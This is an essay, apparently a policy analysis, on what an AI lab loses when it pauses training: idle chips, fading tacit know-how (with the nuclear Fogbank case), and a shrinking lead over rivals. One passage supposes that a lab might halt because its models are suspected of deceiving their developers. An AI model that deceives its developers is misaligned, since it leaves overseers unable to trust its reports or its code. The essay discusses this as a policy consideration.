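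A joint lab would have the fewest alternatives for its idle chips. It might have no paying customers, and its security rules might keep outsiders off its machines. Where the rules allow it, its members could still assign the chips to their own scientists for work such as climate modeling or drug research. That would save much of the hardware's value, but the lab would receive no money unless the members paid for the computing time.

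### What a restart can recover

A lab that pauses cannot recover the months when its chips were most competitive. If it halts for the first year after a new cluster is installed, it resumes with a year-old cluster and has to train its next model against competitors with newer clusters.

The site keeps its value far better than the chips do. Microsoft extended the expected life of its data centers and offices from 15 years to 25, effective July 2026, citing its experience with them. A one-year halt therefore uses up 4 percent of a building's expected life, compared with 17 to 20 percent of the life that most cloud companies assign to a server. The grid connection and much of the cooling equipment also survive, as long as the lab keeps paying for them and the utility cannot reassign unused power. They may still need work because, as Rajgopal notes, new chips can require different power and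 cooling from the old ones.

Restarting on newer chips recovers part of the loss, depending on what the lab had already bought. A lab that was about to spend $10 billion when the halt began gets perhaps 20 to 35 percent more computing for its money if it waits a year. A lab that had just spent the $10 billion could sell the old cluster and buy a new one. If the old chips sell for 70 percent of their original price and new ones do 1.3 times as much work per dollar, the lab ends up with about nine tenths of its former capacity (0.7 × 1.3 = 0.91) without spending new money. Selling costs would lower that figure. The lab would have roughly the capacity it had before the halt, while other developers' capacity would have grown.

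A lab that canceled its orders during a halt might also have to wait for delivery, because it would rejoin the queue behind very large buyers. According to 钛媒体, the bank Nomura forecasts that 20 to 40 percent of Nvidia's NVL72 racks, its large AI systems, will go to Musk in 2027.

The founders of a joint lab could reduce the risk before they buy anything. They could spread purchases over several years, so that the whole fleet is never new when a halt begins, and pay suppliers for the right to postpone deliveries. That right would cost money in a shortage, but the supplier could at least sell the postponed chips to any other buyers who were waiting.

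## Know-how that fades when work stops

A restarted lab can't do much with new chips unless its people still know how to train a model on them. A lab that keeps most of its staff through a halt may still find a year later that they work more slowly, or that their earlier work depended on something they never knew about. Nobody has measured this loss in an AI lab, so the evidence comes from shipyards, aircraft and car factories, and nuclear weapons laboratories.

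### What documents leave out

Explicit knowledge is easy to store and copy because people can put it into words or symbols. Tacit knowledge, by a definition quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*, "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". It passes mainly from person to person. Mackenzie and Spinardi, in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, give the example of riding a bicycle, which most people can do but few can explain, and which nobody teaches a child with a list of instructions. Some laboratory procedures are so particular that even an experienced scientist has to learn them from a colleague or through long trial and error.

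Better record-keeping would preserve only some know-how. An engineer could easily write down the habit of checking a certain valve before start-up, but nobody bothers while everyone on the shift knows about it. Other skills, like a cyclist's sense of balance, are hard to describe at all. And a process may depend on something its operators have never noticed, so they can't write it down or teach it.

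### Uninventing the bomb

People often say that nuclear weapons can't be uninvented, because the knowledge of how to make them will always exist. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, dispute this. Their argument has four steps:

1. Designing a bomb that works takes tacit knowledge as well as physics.
2. Tacit knowledge exists in people, who pass it on by working together.
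3. If design work stopped for long enough, perhaps two generations, the last people with the skill would die without successors.
4. The textbooks would survive, but a later team would have to reinvent much of the weapon instead of copying it.

In 1942 J. Robert Oppenheimer, the future director of the Los Alamos laboratory, thought that three experienced people and perhaps as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems of the atomic bomb. *Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie, 1996) recounts that the first plan for the laboratory had room for 43 people, including secretaries. Less than three years later the laboratory had about 3,000 technical staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had expected to be simple.

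Copying the atomic bomb also took longer than one might expect. In June 1945 the spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch of the American design with measurements. Soviet physicists had Stalin's full support and still needed four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken. Britain also took longer than the Americans, although some of its scientists had worked on the American bomb. Missing skill explains only part of these delays, since both countries also had to build an industry to produce plutonium.

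MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of nuclear weapons laboratories. American designers had simulation programs of up to a million lines of code but insisted that the programs did not replace human judgment. At most a few dozen people in the country were fully experienced in the work.

The two sociologists concede three points against their own conclusion. A later team would know a bomb is possible, which would encourage it to persist. It could draw on related skills from nuclear power and conventional explosives. It might also find a simpler route to a crude weapon than any existing program has taken.

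The first two concessions probably apply even more strongly to a paused AI lab. The lab would know its goal was achievable because it had already built such models, and other developers would have kept many of the same skills in use. A one-year halt is also much shorter than two generations. The nuclear argument explains how know-how can disappear, but gives little reason to think a lab would have to reinvent its methods after a year.

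The three-year voluntary pause in American nuclear testing that began in 1958 is a closer match in length. Designers kept working but could not test their designs. They came to rely more on computer programs and to trust the results more, especially after some senior staff had left. One of MacKenzie's interviewees recalled that "young folks really believe them if the old timers have left".

If an AI lab stopped large training runs but continued small experiments, its researchers would go on predicting how ideas will work at full scale, without full-scale runs to test those predictions. They might feel as capable as ever, and discover that their predictions had become less reliable only when the first large run after the restart went badly.

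### A model of forgetting

Economists model an organization's experience as a stock. Production adds to it, and a fixed share of it disappears each month:

K(t) = d · K(t−1) + q(t−1)

K(t) is the experience at the start of month t, q(t−1) is the previous month's output, and d is the share of experience that survives a month. If d is 1, the organization never forgets, and its experience equals everything it has ever produced. The cost c of producing one unit falls as experience grows:

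c(t) = A · K(t)^(−b)

The constant A sets the overall level of cost, and b determines how fast the organization learns. On an "80 percent learning curve", a common assumption in manufacturing, each doubling of experience cuts the unit cost to 80 percent of its previous level. This means 2^(−b) = 0.8, so b is about 0.32.

During a complete halt, output is zero, so experience only shrinks. If d is 0.96, the share left after a year is 0.96¹², or about 61 percent. Unit cost rises by about 17 percent, since 0.61^(−0.32) is about 1.17. Cost rises much less than experience falls because an experienced producer had learned little from its most recent units. The table shows how much the result depends on d.

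| Experience kept each month | Left after 6 months | Rise in unit cost | Left after 12 months | Rise in unit cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 94% | 2% | 89% | 4% |
| 96% | 78% | 8% | 61% | 17% |
| 75% | 18% | 74% | 3% | 204% |

The same equations show how a plant recovers. Suppose a plant has produced at a steady rate for so long that new experience just replaces what it forgets. It then stops for a year and resumes at the old rate. If it keeps 96 percent of its experience each month, its unit cost is 17 percent above the old level at the restart and still 9 percent above it a year later. If it keeps only 75 percent, its unit cost is triple the old level at the restart but within about 1 percent of it a year later. A plant that forgets quickly recovers sooner because most of its experience came from recent work, which it can soon repeat.

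Over the whole recovery, the extra cost totals about 3.6 months of normal production spending when forgetting is slow and 3.5 months when it is fast. In this model, the speed of forgetting mainly affects when the plant pays the restart cost and hardly changes the total. The timing would matter a great deal to an AI lab, because a lab that performs very badly for its first few months back may fall behind and never catch up.

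### Estimates from ships and airliners

During the Second World War, American shipyards built more than 2,700 Liberty ships, cargo vessels of almost identical design. This made them unusually useful for studying learning, since differences in productivity were unlikely to come from the product. In *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings*, Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990) compared the yards' monthly output with their labor, building berths and past production to estimate how fast past production stopped helping. They estimated that yards retained about 75 percent of their accumulated experience from one month to the next, which would leave only 3 percent of it after a year.

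Shipyards that started later were more productive from the beginning than the early ones had been, but once a yard was running, it seemed to gain nothing from what others were learning. A restarted lab might similarly benefit from methods that became common while it was paused, although its rivals would presumably keep their best methods secret.

*Learning and Forgetting* (Benkard, 2000) estimated a much slower rate of forgetting from records of the labor that went into each of the roughly 250 Lockheed L-1011s, a wide-body airliner. When orders fell in the 1970s and Lockheed cut production, the hours per aircraft rose. A learning curve without forgetting can't explain that rise, because cumulative output never falls. The estimate implies that about 61 percent of experience survives a year, as in the example with d at 0.96. Experience with one version of the aircraft also carried over only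 partly to the next, which suggests that a lab restarting with a new kind of model may be able to use only part of its earlier experience.

Later work casts doubt on the high shipyard figure. Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, built a new data set from National Archives records and found much less forgetting. Thompson (1997), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, had already questioned how much of the productivity gain came from learning. At Calship, one of the largest yards, the rise in output per worker was closely associated with more equipment and lower quality, measured by the chance that a ship would develop fractures serious enough to endanger its crew. If part of the gain came from equipment and hastier work, a model that attributes all of it to experience may also give the wrong estimate of how much the yard forgot.

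A car factory provides evidence that an organization can keep what it learns outside its workers' heads. *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing* (Levitt, List and Syverson, 2013) examines defects at an assembly plant as it started producing new models. The second shift began work weeks after the first, but its defect rate was almost immediately similar to the first shift's. The plant's systems for recording and correcting faults had apparently stored most of the learning.

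These rates do not transfer directly to an AI lab. They come from factories whose output rose and fell, so applying them to a year of no output is an extrapolation. AI researchers also change their methods with every model, whereas factories repeat a product, so some of what researchers forgot in a year would have been out of date anyway.

The forgetting rates may also include experience lost when staff leave. If 3 percent of staff left each month, taking their share of the lab's experience, and the remaining staff forgot 1 percent of theirs, the lab would keep 0.97 × 0.99, or about 96 percent, of its experience each month. With these invented rates, a lab that kept all its staff would retain 89 percent of its experience after a year, and its unit cost would rise by only 4 percent. Because the losses from staff departures and fading know-how overlap, adding separate estimates of them would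 count part of the damage twice.

### Fogbank

Fogbank is the code name of a classified material used in several American nuclear warheads, including the submarine-launched W76. The Y-12 plant in Tennessee made it until 1989. In the early 1990s the government permanently ended production and then dismantled the facility, except for a pilot plant that could make small test quantities.

In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the warheads, began a program to extend the W76's life and needed Fogbank again. It had kept few records of the process, and almost all of the experts had retired or left, according to *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO). The agency recognized the danger and planned to build a new plant early enough to allow two years for relearning the process, to practice in the pilot plant in the meantime,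 and to consider a substitute material.

The agency did not fully carry out any part of the plan. The new plant opened about a year late, after an unrealistic construction schedule and a dispute over safety rules. Work at the pilot plant lapsed after 2003, when the agency moved the money to other warheads, and resumed on a smaller scale than planned. The agency dropped the substitute early on, partly because the Navy preferred a material with a record of nuclear tests and partly because the agency was confident it could make Fogbank again. In its own report on an earlier warhead, it had warned against assuming that "we did it before so we can do it again".

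In March 2007 the agency discovered problems with the final batches. It launched an emergency effort called Code Blue, which made Fogbank a priority for the laboratories and factories, but still missed its September deadline. The first refurbished warhead was finished in September 2008, a year late. GAO put the extra cost at $69 million: $22 million to fix production, $23 million to develop a substitute after all, and $24 million to keep the warhead assembly plant on standby. (The figure of $92 million in some accounts counts the substitute twice.)

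Los Alamos explained the technical cause in *Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained* (2009). The new team had production failures much like those the original scientists had noted, and traced them to an impurity. The old purification process had left some of the impurity in the material, where it slightly changed the structure, and a later stage of production depended on that change. Modern purification removed more of the impurity, which made the product worse. Nobody had documented or controlled the impurity because nobody had known it mattered. The team then worked out the right amount, added it deliberately and monitored it.

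The NNSA denied that it had forgotten the recipe, in answers reprinted in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009). It described the trouble as normal for a complex new factory, though it admitted that retirements had made the task harder. The impurity partly supports this defense, because even a complete set of the original instructions would not have mentioned it, and the retired experts might not have been able to help. If production had continued with the old process, the impurity would probably have stayed in the material without anyone needing to know about it.

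*Curating the Stockpile*, from Nuclear Watch New Mexico, a group critical of new warhead programs, concludes from the Los Alamos article that the government only had to give Fogbank some emphasis to recover it. That makes the recovery sound too easy, since Fogbank got that emphasis under Code Blue and still missed the deadline. GAO blamed the delay mainly on poor management and noted that the new plant's one-year delay almost exactly matched the program's, so lost know-how alone can't explain the whole year.

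The case looks less alarming in context. The $69 million was between 1 and 3 percent of the W76 program's estimated cost, which ranged from $2.1 billion to $6.2 billion as plans and accounting rules changed. The agency recovered the ability to make Fogbank even though it had demolished its factory and waited more than a decade before trying again, and it says the new material is at least as good as the old. The main warning for a short AI halt is that a team can fail to reproduce its own work for a reason missing from its records.

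### What a frontier AI program knows

AI research leaves much better records than Fogbank production did. A lab's methods are largely software, which it can copy exactly, and its computers log almost every step of a training run. The table shows what would probably happen to different kinds of know-how in a year without large runs. No lab has been through such a halt, so these are inferences from how labs work and from the industrial cases.

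| Know-how | Where the lab keeps it | Likely state after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Code, settings and the mix of training data | Files | Intact, but may need changes for new chips |
| What happened in earlier runs | Logs and checkpoints | Intact, though the reasons for decisions may be missing |
| Ideas that failed | Partly in experiment records, partly in memory | Patchy, so the lab may repeat some failures |
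| Which small-scale results hold at full scale | Senior researchers' judgment | Out of practice and untested |
| How to keep a very large run going | The engineers who watch over it | Out of practice |
| Dependencies that nobody has noticed | The particular software, data and chips | Intact only as long as nothing changes |

In 2022 Meta published the logbook of the team that trained its language model OPT-175B. Over about two months, hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts, and the engineers also went back to earlier checkpoints and lowered the learning rate when training became unstable. A newcomer can read what they did each time, but it is harder to learn from a logbook when to step in and when to leave a strange-looking run alone. A team that goes a year without a large run has no chance to practice making those decisions.

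An AI lab could have its own version of the Fogbank impurity. For example, a filter meant to remove duplicate web pages from the training data might also remove a kind of text that makes large runs unstable. If an engineer replaced it with a more accurate filter during the halt, small experiments might go well, but the first large run after the restart could keep failing for no obvious reason.

The AI engineers would have an easier time finding the cause than the team at Y-12, which had no archived copy of its dismantled factory to compare with the new one. The engineers could load the old filter and data, repeat part of an earlier run and look for the point where the two versions diverge. But this comparison works best when little else has changed. After a long halt, the lab would probably want to restart with newer chips and a larger model. The engineers would then have several possible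 causes to separate, and each full-scale test would require an expensive run.

### AI systems as a store of know-how

AI systems now write most of the code at the leading labs, a situation the industrial studies couldn't have covered. If much of the skill is in the models, a lab can preserve it by saving their checkpoints.

A model may have skills that nobody, including its developers, has written down, but a lab can preserve them by copying the whole model onto a disk. Employees may forget their skills during a pause or take them to a rival, while the stored model keeps its own. This weakens the link between tacit knowledge and people on which MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument depends. AI agents' working records also help, because agents usually receive written instructions and log what they try. A lab that kept those logs would have a fuller account of its decisions than most human teams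 leave behind, and a new employee could have an agent search it.

The stored skill is useful only if the lab can run the model. Suppose that 40 percent of a lab's know-how is in files, 30 percent in its AI systems and 30 percent in its staff, and that only the staff's share fades, by 4 percent a month. After a year, the lab has about 88 percent of its know-how, and in the forgetting model its unit cost rises by 4 percent. If it can't use the AI systems, it has only 58 percent and its unit cost rises by 19 percent, slightly more than the 17 percent for an organization whose entire stock of experience fades at the same rate. The shares are invented, and know-how doesn't divide so neatly, but a lab that relies heavily on its models could clearly lose more if it had to restart without them.

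A lab might be able to use its own AI models to help it restart, depending on why it halted. If governments were worried about the size of the next training run, the lab could keep using its current models. If it halted because it suspected its models of deceiving their developers, it could hardly trust them to explain the code they had written. It might have to use older models that know less about its latest methods, or ask people to check a very large amount of code that none of them wrote.

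Heavy use of agents may also leave staff with less skill before a halt begins, because people who direct agents and review summaries get less practice at diagnosing failed runs themselves. The weapons designers also had powerful programs and still thought human judgment was essential, but their programs only carried out calculations, while a current AI agent can propose a diagnosis and test it. On balance, AI systems probably reduce the loss of know-how if the lab can keep using them during a halt, but they may well increase it if the halt was prompted by distrust of the models.

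### Keeping the know-how in use

Archives can preserve files, but people need practice to keep their skills. The nuclear weapons laboratories now work on both. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) describes a division that provides the information its weapons programs rely on, an archive for preserving knowledge, and new ways of teaching weapons work. Disarmament planners want some of the loss that the laboratory is trying to prevent. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) includes the erosion of tacit knowledge among the changes that would make the end of a weapons program hard to reverse.

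An AI lab's equivalent of the Fogbank pilot plant would be a small cluster where the pretraining team kept doing complete training runs well below the forbidden size. These runs would keep the software working and give new staff experience of the whole process. Staff would learn less about problems that appear only at full scale, such as failures across tens of thousands of chips. The team could practice handling some of those separately, for instance by deliberately disconnecting machines during a simulated run.

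The lab could also test its records before it needed them. It could give an archived run to engineers who had not worked on it, forbid them to ask the original team for help, and see whether they could reproduce a few days of training. Every question they could not answer from the records would reveal a gap, which the original team could still fill. Doing the exercise once with AI agents and once without would show how much the lab depended on its models.

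These measures would cost far less than relearning everything, but they aren't free. The warhead assembly plant spent $24 million in one year on standby, partly to maintain its technicians' skills. In a joint lab, the founders would also have to give explicit permission for practice runs, and governments that had just voted to stop might be suspicious of a team that wanted to keep training models. The founders could limit the size of practice runs in advance and let inspectors watch the runs.

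## Losing a lead over rivals

Practice runs can maintain a halted team's skills, but a pause still shrinks the program's lead because its rivals keep training full-size models. With enough money, a lab can hire new staff, buy new chips and relearn its methods after a halt, but it can't undo its rivals' progress. To regain the lead, it has to work faster than they do for a long time.

In the simplest case, the program stops completely and later resumes at its old speed:

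new lead = old lead − pause length × s

Here s is the rival's speed during the pause as a share of its usual speed. It is 1 if the rival carries on as before and 0 if the rival pauses too. The table applies the formula to a six-week pause and a one-year pause.

| Lead before the pause | Rival's speed | Lead after six weeks | Lead after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months (13 weeks) | Full | 7 weeks | None: 39 weeks behind |
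| 3 months (13 weeks) | Half | 10 weeks | None: 13 weeks behind |
| 9 months (39 weeks) | Full | 33 weeks | None: 13 weeks behind |
| 9 months (39 weeks) | Half | 36 weeks | 13 weeks |

If the rival continues at full speed, a six-week pause erases nearly half of a three-month lead but only about 15 percent of a nine-month lead. After a year-long pause, the lab is still ahead only if it started nine months ahead and the rival slowed down.

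A slow restart has the same effect as a longer pause. If a lab with a three-month lead stops for six weeks and then makes no progress for another eight while it rebuilds its team, it has lost 14 weeks and is no longer first.

Winning back a lead takes much longer than losing it. A lab that works 10 percent faster than its rival after restarting gains a tenth of a week each week, so it needs 60 weeks to recover a six-week lead, and the competition may be over by then. A lead can also move elsewhere for decades, as happened in particle physics when CERN took the lead after Congress canceled the Superconducting Super Collider.

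### How far apart the developers are

Amodei estimates that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, in a November 2026 passage that StanislavKrym quotes. Data from the research group Epoch AI fit the first estimate. On the group's Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 came within a tenth of a point of that in late November, about three and a half months later.

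The gap between the United States and China is wider, and more people have measured it. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested a leading Chinese model in April. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) gives a more recent projection.

| When | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 to late 2025 | Best Chinese and best US models | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 (Epoch AI) |
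| January to May 2026 | Best models with published weights and best closed models | 4 months on average (Epoch AI) |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the frontier | About 8 months (CAISI) |
| November 2026 | Chinese models and their competitors | Could reach 9 months (Ahmed) |

The second row is only a rough guide to China, although Chinese companies build many of the best models with published weights.

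Some analysts compare test scores instead, which makes the gap look much smaller. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6 percent in June 2026, down from 9 percent in May and an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October it had fallen to about 3 percent, the state newspaper China Daily reported in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

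A small gap in scores can take months to close. When most models do well on a test, their scores bunch near the top, even if the best model is far better at harder work. Developers can also train a model to do well on particular tests. CAISI compares publicly released models, so it misses any lead a company has in models it keeps to itself.

The gap also changes quickly. In July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the supposed US lead of 6 to 12 months might be gone. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, had just beaten Claude Opus 4.8 in a popular ranking, although Anthropic had replaced that model as its flagship in June. Four months later, Ahmed reported that export controls and a crackdown on copying could leave Chinese developers up to nine months behind. The uncertainty about a program's lead is therefore as large as a three-month pause.

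### What sets a rival's speed

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines how developers with a tenth of the leaders' computing power stay close behind them. These developers can invent better methods, reproduce other labs' ideas or train on the outputs of other labs' models. Only inventing better methods can take a developer past the leader, because a developer that has caught up has nothing better to copy.

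A rival that relies on copying would therefore quickly catch up with a paused lab and then slow down. In the formula, s would start high and fall as the gap closed. The table's one-year figures probably overstate how far such a rival would pull ahead, but the six-week figures would be about right.

Epoch AI roughly estimates that training on another model's outputs, or distillation, can cut the computing power a developer needs by a factor of several, though probably less than ten. When researchers distilled DeepSeek's R1 into smaller models, one with 32 billion parameters scored 94 percent on a mathematics test and 62 percent on hard science questions, compared with 97 and 72 percent for R1 itself. One with 1.5 billion parameters scored only 84 and 34 percent. Distillation needs little data. About 4 billion tokens were enough to distill R1, and the Chinese company MiniMax may have collected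 100 billion from Claude. But a developer probably still has to do its own reinforcement learning to build a model that reasons well across many kinds of task.

Whether a pause slows these rivals depends on what the lab stops doing. If it halts training but keeps selling its models, rivals can go on copying them, though they will eventually run out of better outputs to train on if it stops releasing new ones. The AI Futures Project argues that a slowdown by all US companies would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distill and worse algorithms to steal. A lab that paused alone wouldn't have this effect, since Chinese developers could copy the other American labs.

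Ideas spread even when a company publishes little. After OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, several labs built their own reasoning models within months. A small academic team came close to reproducing the protein-structure system AlphaFold 2 within seven months. But even a rival that understood a new method on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months for a training run.

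A paused lab that has fallen to second place can copy the leader, so it can probably get back near the front with fewer resources than the leader needed, especially if it still has plenty of chips. First place is harder to recover, because copying won't take the lab past the leader.

Unlike ordinary copying, stealing a model's weights removes the whole lead at once. A paused lab is particularly exposed because no newer model replaces its best one during the pause, so an intruder has longer to steal it. But a lab can use a pause to improve its security, as Anthropic is doing. RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, suspects that theft becomes a bigger concern as companies make distillation harder.

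Access to chips probably matters most for Chinese developers. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites an analysis in which Huawei's chips provide 4 percent as much total computing power as Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Anthropic is campaigning for tighter export controls, so it has an interest in showing that they work, but Epoch AI also expects limited access to chips to hold China back for the next two or three years.

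These limits do little to slow OpenAI or Google. If Anthropic paused alone, s would be close to 1 for its American rivals, which are also the closest behind it. A company that paused could therefore lose first place in the United States even while the country stayed well ahead of China.

### AI systems that speed up AI research

Suppose two labs follow the same path, one six weeks behind the other, and AI systems double the speed of research every six months. The labs stay six weeks apart on the calendar, but after a year, six weeks of research produces as much progress as 24 weeks did at the start, and after two years as much as 96 weeks. The gap between their models' capabilities, which customers could hardly notice at first, becomes large.

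The gap in time can grow too if the leading lab has more chips, because it can run more copies of its best models as researchers, and those models are better than its rival's. Epoch AI thinks this could widen the gap in capability even if the ratio of computing power between the labs stayed the same. A lab that loses its lead during a pause would also lose this advantage to the new leader.

Progress seems to have sped up. On Epoch AI's index, the best score rose from 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 154 for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, or a little under one point a month. In early 2026, the models with published weights were four months and 8 points behind the leading models, which implies a pace of about two points a month. This comparison is crude, but it suggests that each month of lead represented about twice as much capability as before.

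Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. But JS Denain, who leads Epoch AI's insights team, says in a September interview (Lambert 2026, *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness*) that the companies' published data are not very strong evidence that the acceleration will soon sustain itself. The most striking figure was that OpenAI researchers' spending on the company's coding agent was doubling every month, but some researchers may just have switched from another OpenAI product.

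METR later estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. This supports Amodei's claim about the speedup, but it doesn't show whether the speed will keep doubling, as it does in the example.

### What the six-week delay postpones

Lifland estimates that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. The estimate comes from the AI Futures Project's model of how AI research speeds up as AI automates it. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the postponement.

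The figure is so low because other work continues. Researchers keep looking for better training methods, so a run that starts in January can use ideas that came too late for a November run. A lab can also put more effort into reinforcement learning on the models it already has. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that Anthropic has pointed to both effects as weaknesses of any limit on pretraining.

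Reinforcement learning after pretraining can make a model much more capable. Lorica compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on that later stage.

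Restrictions on research itself cause much longer delays. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same model to estimate how long labs would take to reach superintelligence (ASI) if they had to wait before using each new AI model in their own research. Larsen and Dean roughly estimated the delay from capping the share of computing power that labs may spend on capability research.

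| Restriction | What it postpones | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days (Lifland) |
| 14-day wait before using each new model for research | Superintelligence | 37 days (Gould and Bostock) |
| 60-day wait before using each new model for research | Superintelligence | 126 days (Gould and Bostock) |
| 60- to 90-day wait before using each new model for research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months (Lifland) |
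| 15 percent cap on computing for capability research | Runaway acceleration of AI research | About a year (Larsen and Dean) |

A wait applies to every new model, so its effects add up, whereas Anthropic has postponed only one run. Researchers keep using the previous model during a wait, which limits how much the wait slows research because that model is only slightly worse. All five figures come from one group's forecasting method, and nobody can yet check them against events.

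These delays make a capability arrive later than it otherwise would have. That is also different from losing a lead, which means that the gap between two labs shrinks. Suppose a lab is 13 weeks ahead of a rival, and any lab that pauses stops all work while the others continue at full speed.

| Who halts | The first lab gets the capability | The leader's position afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Both labs, for 6 weeks | 6 weeks later | 13 weeks ahead |
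| The leader, for 6 weeks | 6 weeks later | 7 weeks ahead |
| The leader, for 26 weeks | 13 weeks later | 13 weeks behind |

If the leader halts alone for half a year, the rival reaches the capability first. The second 13 weeks of the halt lose the leader its position without delaying the capability any further. A halt by both labs delays the capability without changing their relative positions.

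If Anthropic starts selling its next model six weeks late, its commercial lead could be up to six weeks shorter for a while. But the company may still reach a later, more dangerous level of capability only a few days behind schedule, because its research never stopped. This difference helps explain how Amodei can call six weeks very substantial while Lifland calls the effect small.

### The nuclear test moratorium

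The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958, when they began talks on a permanent ban. They had no treaty and no inspections. At the end of 1959, President Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing but promised to give notice first. All three countries continued the pause.

In July 1961, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told his weapons scientists that nuclear tests would resume in the autumn. The physicist Andrei Sakharov objected that this would mainly help the Americans, but Khrushchev overruled him. The Soviet Union announced its decision on August 30 and exploded a bomb in the atmosphere two days later. By early November it had carried out more than 50 tests, including the largest nuclear explosion ever, at about 50 megatons.

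President Kennedy ordered underground tests on September 5, and the first took place in Nevada ten days later, in a tunnel complex that the laboratories had used before the moratorium. Atmospheric tests took much longer to prepare because the United States had to assemble ships, aircraft and instruments in the Pacific and needed British permission to use Christmas Island. The first took place on April 25, 1962, almost eight months after the Soviet Union had resumed testing.

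Lack of preparation was only one cause of the delay. Kennedy was reluctant to put more fallout into the air and waited until November to announce that preparations were under way. He also hoped for a treaty until the last moment. But in March 1962 he told the public that the Soviet tests had brought real gains in weaponry, and that the United States could not simply stay ready for the next surprise, because a free society could not keep its best scientists preparing for experiments that might never happen.

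The moratorium shows how the lead formula applies to a joint pause. While everyone complies, s is zero and nobody gains. Once one side resumes, the other loses ground for as long as it takes to notice, decide and restart. A lab that needed 12 weeks to restart after a rival broke the pause would lose 12 weeks of its lead. Atmospheric testing fits this pattern, although the United States started well ahead, with more than twice as many tests by the end of 1958, and had its busiest year of testing in 1962.

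Readiness to resume testing became a political condition of the next agreement. In August 1963, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning all nuclear tests except those underground. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff supported it on four conditions: a vigorous program of underground tests, modern laboratories that could attract and keep good scientists, the ability to resume atmospheric tests promptly, and better detection of foreign tests. Kennedy promised the Senate in writing that he would meet these conditions, and the Senate approved the treaty 80 to 19 in September.

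These conditions were not part of the treaty, but because of them the government spent years keeping a base at Johnston Atoll in the Pacific and a set of instrumented aircraft ready for tests that never took place. Scientists also flew the aircraft to observe solar eclipses, which gave the crews realistic practice. This suggests that Kennedy had been too pessimistic about keeping a testing program on standby, at least for a country willing to pay for it and give its scientists other work.

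### Keeping a lead or spending it

In its paper *2028*, Anthropic argues that democracies must build the most powerful AI first, because authoritarian governments could use it for repression and war. It also thinks a large lead makes development safer, because in a close race companies would be tempted to release models before testing them properly, and governments might hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. Anthropic believes that tighter chip controls and action against distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, and that safety talks with China would go best with such a lead.

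Amodei makes a similar case for a company keeping its own lead, because a leading company can set an example on safety that others feel they have to follow. But he acknowledges that being ahead also speeds up the whole field, and that a company in second place can still set an example, though with less influence. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that if a company can raise standards from second place, racing to be first in order to raise them isn't worth it, especially since he thinks Anthropic's standards are still far too low.

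Some precautions cost too little to have much effect on a lead. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the safety rules under discussion at the time would add about 1 percent to the cost of training a model, mostly through complexity, extra staff and delay. A long halt, by contrast, uses up the lead directly.

One can also argue that the purpose of a lead is to make a pause possible. Amodei writes in the September essay that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment. A lead is one way to get that time. If the United States is 6 to 12 months ahead of China, it could halt for that long before China drew level, or for 12 to 24 months if the halt halved China's speed. A single American company could halt for only a few months before another one passed it.

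Lifland thinks even the national lead is far too small to get the risk very low, which would take many years of slowdown. If talks with China fail, Lifland would resume development slowly, gradually using up the lead. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions.

A program can use up its lead only once, so it also has to decide when to pause. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models then available were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. That is a reason to save the lead until researchers can learn more. But if AI is speeding up research, a program gives up more capability for each week it pauses later on, and a company that has defended its lead for years may keep finding reasons to delay.

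On balance, a lead that nobody would use for a pause does little for safety beyond keeping a worse developer out of first place. But nobody can measure a lead to within a few weeks, so a program that planned to pause for the full length of its lead could easily end up behind its rivals.

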